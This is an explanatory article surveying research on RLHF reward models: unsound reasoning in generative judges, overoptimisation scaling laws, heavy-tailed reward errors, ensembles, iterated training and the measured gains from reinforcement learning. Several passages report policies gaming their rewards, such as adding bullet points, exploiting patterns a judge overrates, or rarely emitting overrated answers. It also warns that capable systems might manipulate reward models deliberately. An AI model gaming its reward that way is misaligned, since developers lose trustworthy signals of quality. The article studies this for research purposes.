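Accuracy also doesn't show why a reward model prefers an answer. Researchers can study this with generative judges that write out their reasoning. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. One answer is sympathetic and has bullet points, while the other is clinical and tells the user to practise more. A judge correctly picks the sympathetic answer, but only because its bullet points are easy to scan.

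A judge that rewards bullet points appears accurate on a fixed benchmark as long as the better answers tend to have them. In training, however, the policy can add bullet points to any answer and earn a higher reward whether or not the answer has improved.

Lai and colleagues compared two generative judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, on three sets of comparisons. The last two columns give the share of each judge's correct verdicts that came with unsound reasons.

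| Comparisons | Qwen3-14B, correct | RRM-32B, correct | Qwen3-14B, unsound | RRM-32B, unsound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2, as pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

The researchers then used each judge as the reward for training Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, the policy kept improving on tests of general chat, science, code and instruction following. With RRM-32B as the judge, the policy's average score on the same tests collapsed, although the two judges were almost equally accurate.

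They also calculated a stricter score, the share of all comparisons in which a judge gave both the right verdict and sound reasons. On HelpSteer3, a dataset of human comparisons with written explanations, this score correlated at 0.947 with the later performance of the policies, compared with 0.366 for ordinary accuracy.

That contrast depends heavily on one of the seven judges, RRM-32B. Without it, the published scores give correlations of about 0.90 for the stricter score and 0.81 for ordinary accuracy. The other six judges all started from Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B. Ordinary accuracy was thus a reasonable guide among judges built from similar models, but it missed the one that failed badly, which is the case where a developer most needs a warning. Reasons counted as "sound" if Gemini 3 Pro, another language model, found them consistent with reference reasons. Gemini had written those reference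 reasons itself or, for HelpSteer3, compiled them from human reviews. The researchers checked Gemini's judgements against those of human annotators.

Lai and colleagues tested this more directly by training two 8-billion-parameter judges, rewarding one for correct verdicts alone and the other only when both its verdict and its reasons were right. The judges' accuracy differed by no more than 0.6 percentage points on all three sets, but the policy trained with the first judge averaged 57.6 and the policy trained with the second averaged 59.7. The second policy did better in maths, in code and on two tests of general chat, but worse at following precise instructions.

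*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the reasons AI judges give for preferring an answer with those of human annotators. In one case, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose the same answer as the annotators. The annotators gave four reasons, including that the losing answer left out the game's name and broke the length limit. o3's reasons matched three of these, while o3-mini's matched none and included praise for the winning answer's emojis.

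Training a judge on verdicts alone made its reasons worse. It recovered 21% of the human reasons, down from 25%, and the share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. When Wang and colleagues also rewarded the judge for matching human reasons, it recovered 37%. A policy trained with this second judge scored 69.1% on creative writing in Arena Hard v2, a test of chatbots, compared with 62.0% for a policy trained with the first. But the second judge was also more accurate, scoring 82.0% on JudgeBench compared with 75.7%, so the higher policy score could come from better reasons, more correct verdicts or both.

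Neither study shows that the written reasons caused the verdicts, since a judge could pick a winner first and justify the choice afterwards. What the reasons leave out may still be a useful warning sign. For example, a judge that never mentions a broken length limit probably hasn't checked it.

### Which accuracy to measure

The answers a reward model needs to rank accurately depend on how a developer uses it. Wen and colleagues sorted answers by gold reward and measured accuracy on pairs from different parts of the ranking. The most informative pairs set a middling answer against a poor one for best-of-N, and a very good answer against a middling one for PPO. PPO moves a policy further towards high-reward answers, so the reward model's ability to rank those correctly matters more. Many benchmark pairs contain an obviously bad answer, and a reward model can score well on them without this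 ability.

A reward model also has to be accurate for the policy being trained. Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama policies with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9, and found that the best reward model differed from one policy to another. The lowest-scoring reward model produced the highest reward variance for every policy and the largest increase in its own reward, but because it was inaccurate, the gold reward did not rise to match.

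The evidence is less clear on whether the test answers must come from the policy itself. In the Pythia experiment, the reward model trained only on other models' answers was 76% accurate on such answers and 59% accurate on the policy's own. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this pattern trained policies poorly. Wen and colleagues found no consistent advantage in testing on the policy's own answers. However, their ten reward models shared a starting model and training comparisons and differed only in how many labels were reversed, so one that did well on one model's answers would probably do well on another's. Reward models from different developers differ in many more ways, so testing them on the policy's own answers is the safer choice.

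The prompts used to measure accuracy also matter. For best-of-N, Wen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.61 between a reward model's accuracy on maths prompts and the policy's results in maths, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on other kinds of prompt. For PPO, the correlation was only 0.15 even for accuracy on maths prompts, and they suggest this is because different kinds of prompt affect one another during training. A developer who wants a better maths policy should therefore test the reward model on maths, but can't assume that high accuracy there will lead to better maths results after PPO on mixed prompts.

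A useful test would be to collect several of the current policy's answers to each prompt in a sample of training prompts, and have qualified people or automatic checks rank them. The order of the answers and the gaps between them could then be compared with the reward model's scores. The test would need repeating during training because the policy's answers change.

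## What happens when a model is optimised hard against a reward model?

An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, so selecting for high scores also selects for the reward model's errors. Light selection usually still improves the answers. Harder selection can favour overrated answers so strongly that the answers get worse while their scores keep rising. Researchers call this *overoptimisation*. They call the learned score the *proxy reward* because it stands in for the gold reward, which is what developers want to raise.

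### How errors come to dominate

Suppose the quality of a policy's answers follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's score is the answer's quality plus a random error with the same spread. This reward model ranks 75% of pairs correctly, slightly better than InstructGPT's did. In best-of-N sampling with N = 16, the highest score averages 2.5, of which 1.25 is quality and 1.25 is error. A perfect reward model would pick answers with an average quality of 1.77.

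In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton prove the general rule for this case. When quality and error are independent bell curves centred on zero, the expected quality of an answer with score $s$ is

$$s \times \frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of error}}$$

With noise of this kind, quality always rises with the score, though by less than you would expect from the score, so the noise can't explain a decline in quality.

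A decline can occur when the highest scores go mainly to bad answers. Take the three bear stories again, with new numbers. The policy writes the plain story 80% of the time, the livelier one 19% of the time, and the florid one, in which the bear never goes home, 1% of the time. Their true values are 0, 1 and −1, but the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. Best-of-N then gives these results:

| N | Livelier story chosen | Florid story chosen | Average score | Average true value |
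|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 1% | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 55% | 4% | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 82% | 15% | 1.12 | 0.67 |
| 64 | 53% | 47% | 1.47 | 0.05 |
| 256 | 8% | 92% | 1.92 | −0.85 |

The reward model correctly ranks 94% of pairs of different stories sampled from this policy. It misjudges only one story, which the policy almost never writes, so the mistake barely affects the result of an accuracy test until selection makes that story common.

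### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure this pattern precisely, but that would have taken a very large number of human judgements, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They used this "gold" reward model to choose the preferred answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. Finally, they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-N or PPO, and scored the results with the gold reward model.

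They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-N it has an exact formula. Rank all the answers the policy might write by their scores, and let $u$ be an answer's position, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Any of the N samples can be the winner, and the other N − 1 must all rank below it, so best-of-N multiplies the probability of an answer at position $u$ by $N u^{N-1}$. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the winning answers gives

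$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

if no two answers have the same score. For N = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats. Because of the logarithm, KL grows slowly: 1,000 samples give 5.9 nats and 60,000 give 10.

With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gain in gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

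Gao and colleagues fitted the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately for each method. A larger $\alpha$ means a faster rise, and a larger $\beta$ means an earlier and steeper fall. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL of its peak. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then held on new data up to N = 60,000.

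Reinforcement learning needed many more nats of KL divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the policy and to overoptimise it. At equal proxy reward, the two methods' curves looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. A nat of KL therefore doesn't measure the same amount of optimisation in both methods. Policy changes that have nothing to do with the reward can also add to the divergence.

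In reinforcement learning, a larger reward model mostly delayed and reduced the decline, because $\alpha$ was nearly the same for every size while $\beta$ fell steadily as size increased. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Four passes through the same comparisons were no better than one, while four times as many different comparisons helped substantially.

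The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than the smaller one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was nearly the same. The larger policy did not exploit the reward model faster, contrary to what Gao and colleagues expected. They tested only two sizes, though, and warn that their curves may not hold for systems capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

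### How much can more comparisons buy?

Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for the effect of data. Four years later, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ nats on the KL divergence, they argue, the largest attainable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

They derive this from a simplified model in which the quality of every possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability $p$. The reference policy knows nothing about quality. The average gain $\Delta$ over that policy then obeys

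$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The limit from $K$ follows from a general inequality. For any quantity $f$, its average under a new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of $e^f$ under the reference policy. Let $f$ be $t$ times the amount by which an answer's quality exceeds the mean, where $t$ is any positive number. For a bell curve, the logarithm of the average of $e^f$ is $t^2\sigma^2/2$. The inequality becomes $t\Delta \le K + t^2\sigma^2/2$, and dividing by $t$ gives

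$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest when $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The limit from $M$ comes from counting answers. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and on average at most $2pM$ of these suit the prompt. The developer has no information about any other answer, so choosing one gives no gain on average. The policy can at best pick the best of about $2pM$ answers, and the best of $n$ draws from a bell curve beats the average by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$. No method of training a reward model can exceed this limit within the simplified model. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a developer can come within a constant factor of the limit by choosing about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers and comparing every pair of them.

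The formula implies steeply diminishing returns from more data. The square root of $\log M$ is 2.63 for 1,000 comparisons and 3.55 for 300,000, so 300 times as much data raises it by only about 35%. Doubling the value for 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons. The useful amount of KL divergence also grows slowly, since going from 1,000 to 300,000 comparisons adds 5.7 to $\log M$, which would justify about 5.7 more nats.

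To test the dependence on $M$, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they sampled up to 8,192 answers and found the N at which best-of-N gave the highest gold reward. A straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks with noise-free labels, and about 95% to 96% when roughly a third of the labels were flipped at random according to the Bradley-Terry formula. Reweighting the sampled answers by the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective gave similar results.

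The experiment is strong evidence for slow growth and weaker evidence for the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted almost as well as its square root without noise (99.0% against 99.2%), and $\log M$ fitted slightly better with noise. The fitted lines also have their own intercepts, so a 35% rise in the formula's value need not mean a 35% rise in the measured gain. The proof assumes that a comparison carries no information about answers outside it, but reward models are trained to score new answers. The probability $p$ is a rough stand-in for how far comparisons carry over to new prompts, and nobody knows its value for a real reward model.

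### When a KL penalty doesn't help

Gao and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty made the policy stop closer to its starting point but didn't raise the gold reward at any given KL distance. The effect was much like ending training early, although they warn that this may depend on their training settings.

A KL penalty can fail much worse if the reward model occasionally makes very large errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study errors with a *heavy tail*, meaning that the probability of an error larger than $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. They prove that, with such errors, some policies can earn an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence and no improvement in true quality.

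A policy can raise its average reward by very rarely giving an answer that the reward model greatly overrates. Suppose a policy copies the reference policy, except that it picks an answer whose error exceeds $t$ just often enough to add at least 10 points to the average reward. The reference policy produces such an answer with probability $1/t^3$ in the heavy-tailed case below and $e^{-t}$ in the light-tailed case.

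| Error exceeds | Share of answers | KL with a heavy tail | KL with a light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the light tail, raising the average reward by 10 points always requires about 10 nats of KL divergence. With the heavy tail, the divergence required shrinks towards zero, because extreme errors, though rare, are still common enough for a tiny change in the policy to raise the average. In the last row, 99.999% of the answers come from the reference policy, so people would notice almost no difference, even though the average reward has risen by 10 points.

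These policies are possible in theory, but training may not find them, and they can't exist if the reward has a maximum value. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them. The distribution of scores for ordinary model-written text looked close to a bell curve. A search for high-scoring strings of tokens found only small gains from very improbable text. Using the best string 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of over 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, so it doesn't rule out heavy tails.

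Kwa and colleagues prove that loosening the penalty keeps raising true quality when the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, yet Gao and colleagues saw quality fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality, because the features that inflate the score also make the answer worse. In the florid bear story, for example, the writing that raises the score comes with a missing ending. If they are right, a developer can't solve the problem simply by capping extreme scores.

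### DPO and judges that write their verdicts

DPO can also be over-optimised, even though it has no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven strengths of the KL penalty. With all three methods, performance rose and then fell as KL grew. When the penalty was weak, models often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse.

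The curve that Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, though a simple quadratic in $d$ did about as well. The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO hardly did at all. Correcting for DPO's tendency to favour long answers changed the relation between KL and performance but didn't remove the decline, so the models weren't exploiting length alone.

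Policies can also be over-optimised against generative judges. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), Raychev, Lile and Rafailov trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on votes for Reddit stories and used its verdicts as the gold standard. They trained smaller judges to match it, then used each one to train a policy by picking winners among the policy's new stories. They measured performance in Elo, a rating that rises with wins and falls with losses. With one 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before answering, the policy's gold rating peaked at 803 and later fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, this means the gold judge would pick the peak version over the later one about 85% of the time. At that later point, a policy trained with a version of the same small judge that had not yet been trained to match the gold judge had a higher rating, 542.

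Judges that gave a verdict without reasoning were less accurate on fixed pairs of stories, but they produced policies with a higher peak score from the gold judge in seven of eight matched comparisons. This isn't clear evidence against reasoning, because the two kinds of judge were trained by different methods. The gold judge also answered without reasoning, so it may have shared more errors with the judges that did the same than with the reasoning judges. A smaller follow-up with a different gold judge was inconclusive.

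### Remedies and their measured effects

If reward models make different mistakes, a developer can train several and distrust the answers they disagree on. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They tried three ways to combine the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

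Suppose all five reward models give the livelier bear story a 1, while four give the florid story a 2 and the fifth gives it −1. The florid story wins on average score, with 1.4. It loses if each story is judged by its lowest score, which is −1 for the florid story. It also loses if half the variance of the five scores is subtracted from the average, because its variance is 1.44 and its result is 0.68. Under these two pessimistic rules, the florid story loses even though only one reward model penalises its missing ending.

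For best-of-N, ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% compared with single reward models, and by about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. The two pessimistic rules showed no overoptimisation up to N = 12,500, but plain averaging did when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced the final gold reward.

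Ensembles can't help with an error that all the members share. The five reward models started from the same pretrained model and were trained on the same comparisons, so they would probably all learn any consistent bias in the data, such as annotators' preference for confident answers.

Fresh comparisons address a different weakness, that the reward model has never seen the kind of answers the policy now writes. Gao and colleagues worked out what their curve would imply if a developer divided training into $k$ rounds and trained a new reward model before each. Under simplifying assumptions, the gold reward rises by

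$$\beta d \log k$$

over a single round of the same total length. Two rounds add $0.69\,\beta d$, three add $1.10\,\beta d$ and four add $1.39\,\beta d$, so each extra round adds less than the one before.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with small models and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed above zero even at high KL divergence. Training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far worked better than using only the latest ones. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

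The starting point of each round also mattered, and restarting from the SFT model was the safest choice. When the researchers instead continued from the previous round's policy, one that had already overoptimised often failed to recover, even with a better reward model. However, restarting discards whatever the earlier rounds achieved.

New comparisons correct a reward model's errors only where annotators can see them. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that repeated rounds can leave the policy and its evaluator with shared blind spots. If annotators don't check facts, a policy that invents convincing ones will keep winning the new comparisons, and each new reward model will learn to reward this.

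### The gold rewards are models, not people

The main objection to this research is that almost none of it measures what people think. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses GPT-4o instead of human judges and gives the usual reasons, that human evaluation is expensive and too slow to follow a training run. Measuring a win rate near 50% to within two percentage points takes about 2,400 comparisons, so plotting a ten-point curve for each of five reward models would take 120,000.

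A gold reward model can be a poor substitute for a person. Gao and colleagues print the answers that best-of-N selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With N = 10, it selected the correct answer, "A sponge", which the gold reward model scored 0.48. With N = 30,000, it selected a statement about potholes as a structural vulnerability in roads, which the gold reward model scored 0.55. Most people would surely rank these two answers the other way round, although one riddle is weak evidence about averages.

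Simulation could make overoptimisation look milder than it is. Gold and proxy reward models often come from similar pretrained models and may share errors, and a policy that exploits a shared error scores well on both. Gao and colleagues also point out that their set-up leaves out the gap between what annotators choose and what they want. But a gold reward model may be unreliable on the strange answers that hard optimisation produces, so some of the measured decline could come from the gold model's errors. These biases could affect where measured quality peaks and how much a remedy appears to help.

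The decline itself also appears when people judge the outputs, as in the summarisation experiment by Stiennon and colleagues. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) found the same decline with general instructions when they trained on human comparisons and had people judge the results.

Dubois and colleagues also found that the decline doesn't always appear in simulations. It was absent when GPT-4, given a single set of instructions, supplied the comparisons, even though GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another (65% against 66%). It appeared when the researchers used 13 different simulated annotators and reversed a quarter of the choices at random. They suspect that variation between annotators is part of the cause, but it can't be the only cause, since Gao and colleagues saw a decline with perfectly consistent labels.

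In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues split their human comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised policies against only one of them. According to Lambert, the other reward model's scores stopped keeping pace with the first's after about 150,000 training samples. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) adds that larger reward models were much more robust, and that weekly retraining on fresh human feedback substantially raised the ratings that crowdworkers gave the policy. Those ratings are direct evidence from people that retraining helps. The split test is less direct, because both reward models learned from the same pool of workers. For example, those workers often liked dead web links, so adding such links would probably raise both models' scores.

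## How much does the reinforcement learning add?

If a developer stops training before overoptimisation sets in, the measured gain from reinforcement learning depends on the baseline. A pretrained model that has never learned to follow instructions is easy to beat, while one trained on good demonstrations is harder. Even the harder comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the RLHF model has also learned from extra human judgements. To isolate it, researchers have to compare RLHF with other uses of the same preference data, such as DPO or best-of-N.

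### The early win rates

In the 2020 summarisation study by Stiennon and colleagues, annotators compared each model's summary with the Reddit poster's own. They preferred the summary from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback 61% of the time, but preferred the one from a supervised model ten times larger only 43% of the time. The 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model won about 70% of the time. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* puts that figure at 65% after correcting for the model's longer summaries. Annotators gave 45% of this model's summaries a perfect score, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the posters' own summaries.

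The supervised models learned to imitate the posters, so it isn't surprising that they did no better than them. The annotators' choices contained information about quality that the demonstrations lacked. A fairer baseline would have imitated high-quality summaries that cost as much to collect as the comparisons, but the researchers couldn't afford to build one. The comparisons alone took thousands of hours of annotators' time. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) later reproduced the study's main trends with open Pythia models, whose gains also grew with model size.

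For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues measured how often annotators preferred the 175-billion-parameter version to other models of the same size:

| Baseline | InstructGPT preferred |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with worked examples in the prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning | 73% |

A better prompt closed much of the gap to plain GPT-3 without any training. SFT did better than prompting in the researchers' other results. The two look equally good in the last two rows, but those rows come from separate comparisons with margins of error of a few points.

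Annotators preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and so did a second group of annotators who had supplied none of the training data.

### Worth a 130-fold larger model?

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) converts such results into *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which a developer would have to increase pretraining compute to get the same improvement without the new method. If a small model with the method beats a large one without it, the gain is at least the ratio of the large model's training compute to the small model's.

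All the GPT-3 models trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so their compute was proportional to their size. The smallest RLHF model, with 1.3 billion parameters, did better on human ratings than the largest SFT model, which had 175 billion and was about 135 times larger. Davidson and colleagues therefore estimate that RLHF improved ratings over SFT by more than a 130-fold increase in size would. They multiply this by a factor of 30 for SFT over prompting to get a total of more than 3,900. The total is less certain because it assumes that the two gains compound, and nobody had trained a GPT-3 that large to check.

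InstructGPT showed little or no gain on many standard language benchmarks. Ouyang and colleagues found that PPO lowered scores on several, including tests of reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Mixing some pretraining updates into PPO reversed most of the decline, but a stronger KL penalty did not.

Both findings can be true because they concern different tasks. Standard benchmarks mostly test classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of the customers' prompts. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. GPT-3 could write stories, but it wasn't trained to treat a request for one as an instruction, so it could respond with more story assignments. More pretraining would have made it better at predicting text, but wouldn't necessarily have made it follow the request.

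The arithmetic of compute-equivalent gain exaggerates such cases. If a method adds $g$ points and each tenfold increase in compute adds $s$ points, the method is worth a compute factor of

$$10^{g/s}$$

A 15-point gain is equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute if that increase also adds 15 points. If a tenfold increase adds only 2 points, the same gain is equivalent to increasing compute by a factor of over 30 million. Davidson and colleagues warn that a high estimate may only mean that extra compute does little for the task. They also call the InstructGPT figure overly optimistic, because it measures human preference, which is what the training optimised. They caution against comparisons with undertrained large models, which probably applies here because the largest GPT-3 model was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, compared with about 230 for the smallest.

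The measure can give odd results, as it does on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Davidson and colleagues credit InstructGPT with a gain of over 130 on this test, because the 1.3-billion-parameter version beat the largest GPT-3. But Ouyang and colleagues found that this small InstructGPT did slightly worse than the GPT-3 of the same size. If both comparisons scored the test the same way, the small GPT-3 must have beaten the largest one, and the apparent gain came from larger models doing worse.

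### The same comparisons without reinforcement learning

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared DPO and PPO on the same preference data in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They started from the SFT version of Tülu 2 13B, an open model based on Llama 2, which averaged 56.8 across 11 benchmarks grouped by skill. For each of five datasets, they trained one copy with DPO and another with PPO, using a reward model trained on the same comparisons for PPO.

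| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes, 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| StackExchange votes | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar (synthetic) | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback (synthetic) | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO every time, but by only 0.7 points on average. It was better at coding, safety and reasoning, and worse at truthfulness. Switching from the worst dataset to the best added 6.3 points with either algorithm. Using a reward model with 70 billion parameters instead of 13 billion raised the best PPO result by another 0.6 points, to 62.8. Ivison and colleagues therefore rank data quality as most important, followed by the algorithm and then the reward model. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, PPO raised the score from 54.1 to about 60, which was also close to their DPO result.

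"Quality" here means whatever raises the benchmark average. Training by DPO on the Chatbot Arena data, which consists of real people's votes, lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the site's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. The largest improvement in this study came from changing whose judgement the model learned. The best dataset, UltraFeedback, gets its ratings from a language model, which scores each answer on several criteria.

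Best-of-N is a stronger alternative to PPO than DPO is. When the 70-billion-parameter reward model picked from 16 answers by the SFT model, the average score on tests with long answers rose by 10.3 points, compared with 5.8 points for the 13-billion-parameter reward model. Little of that 4.5-point advantage remained when the reward models were used for PPO, although the PPO average covers a wider set of tests.

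In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that RLHF at ByteDance performed only about as well as taking the best of five SFT answers. By the formula for best-of-N, choosing from five answers gives a KL divergence from the SFT model of just 0.8 nats. Reinforcement learning still has a practical advantage, because the developer trains the model once, while best-of-five requires five answers and a reward model every time someone uses the system.

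### Early gains and a plateau

A modest gain might mean that the training was too small. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) tried more prompts, more sampled answers per prompt, and larger reward models and policies. Their main policy, GLM4-9B, averaged 50.7 after SFT on five tests of maths, science, coding and general knowledge. Eight set-ups using PPO or GRPO raised this to between 52.0 and 53.9.

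Most of the improvement came early in training. The reward kept rising as training went through the more than 200,000 prompts the researchers had collected, but maths and coding results soon levelled off. Sampling four answers per prompt instead of one helped, but going from four to sixteen added much less. With four samples, replacing a 9-billion-parameter reward model with a 32-billion one raised the PPO average by 1.2 points, well short of the benefit in best-of-N. On a test of general chat, training with the smaller reward model produced the better policy, perhaps because the larger one had learned more of the noise in people's choices.

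Larger policies also gained less. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for a policy with 9 billion parameters to 1.9% for one with 200 billion. Hou and colleagues suspect that inaccurate rewards are the cause. A stronger policy also has fewer easy mistakes left to correct, and the reward model here was much smaller than the largest policy. Gains grew with policy size in the summarisation study, but that doesn't contradict this result, because Stiennon and colleagues made the reward model the same size as the policy.

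Shen and colleagues found a similar plateau with more data and larger models (about 25 and 150 billion parameters). Adding five million prompts to the original one million brought no improvement. Performance peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined. They attribute this to two bottlenecks.

One problem was reward hacking, in which a policy earns reward by exploiting flaws in how its answers are scored. The researchers' generative judge compared each answer with a reference and gave 0.5 for a tie. About 90% of the new prompts received scores above 0.5, which should have meant that the policy almost always beat the references. When the researchers read the answers, they found many that were worse than the references but contained patterns the judge overrated, and the worst hacking occurred where scores were highest.

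The other bottleneck was that the policy's answers became steadily more alike during training. This is a problem for users who want variety, and also for the algorithm, because PPO and GRPO learn from differences in reward.

How long training kept improving results depended on the source of the reward. On tasks where a program checked the answer, results improved throughout training. They improved for about 2,800 steps where a judge had a known correct answer to compare with, and for about 2,100 where the reward came from a Bradley-Terry model or from a judge using reference answers that such a model had chosen. The tasks also differed, so the reward may not explain the whole pattern. But the pattern suggests that Hou and colleagues found a limit of learned rewards more than of reinforcement learning. Developers now use far more compute for reinforcement learning than these experiments did,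 much of it with verifiable rewards.

Shen and colleagues got better results by keeping only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest rewards, where reward hacking was least likely, and by training on coding and maths first. Human evaluators' overall score for the larger model rose from 64.4 to 67.6. Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts made the results worse.

### What newer reports find at the preference stage

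Open training reports from 2025 and 2026 test the preference stage separately, but that stage often involves no human judgement. In *delta learning*, a developer pairs an answer from a larger model with one from a smaller model and labels the larger model's answer as preferred, without anyone reading either. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) applied this to the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, using answers from Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. DPO on these pairs raised the SFT model's average score from 57.2 to 63.4. Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 31 to 43, and its score on a chat test judged by a language model rose from 12 to 36. One coding score fell slightly.

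Even the preferred answers came from a model less than half the size of the one being trained, so imitation is unlikely to explain a gain this large. The gain seems to come from the contrast between better and worse answers. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of fully open models, supports this. Further SFT on the preferred answers made the model worse, while DPO on the same answers paired with weaker ones improved it. The best results came from SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

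The preference stage can also make a model worse for reasons unrelated to the preference data. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with many small subnetworks, called experts, only a few of which process each token. DPO at first left it less accurate than the SFT model. A mechanism that spreads work evenly across experts was still running with its pretraining settings, and it changed the top-ranked expert for 54% of tokens. With the mechanism off, the top-ranked expert changed for 5% of tokens, and DPO made answers more helpful without harming reasoning.

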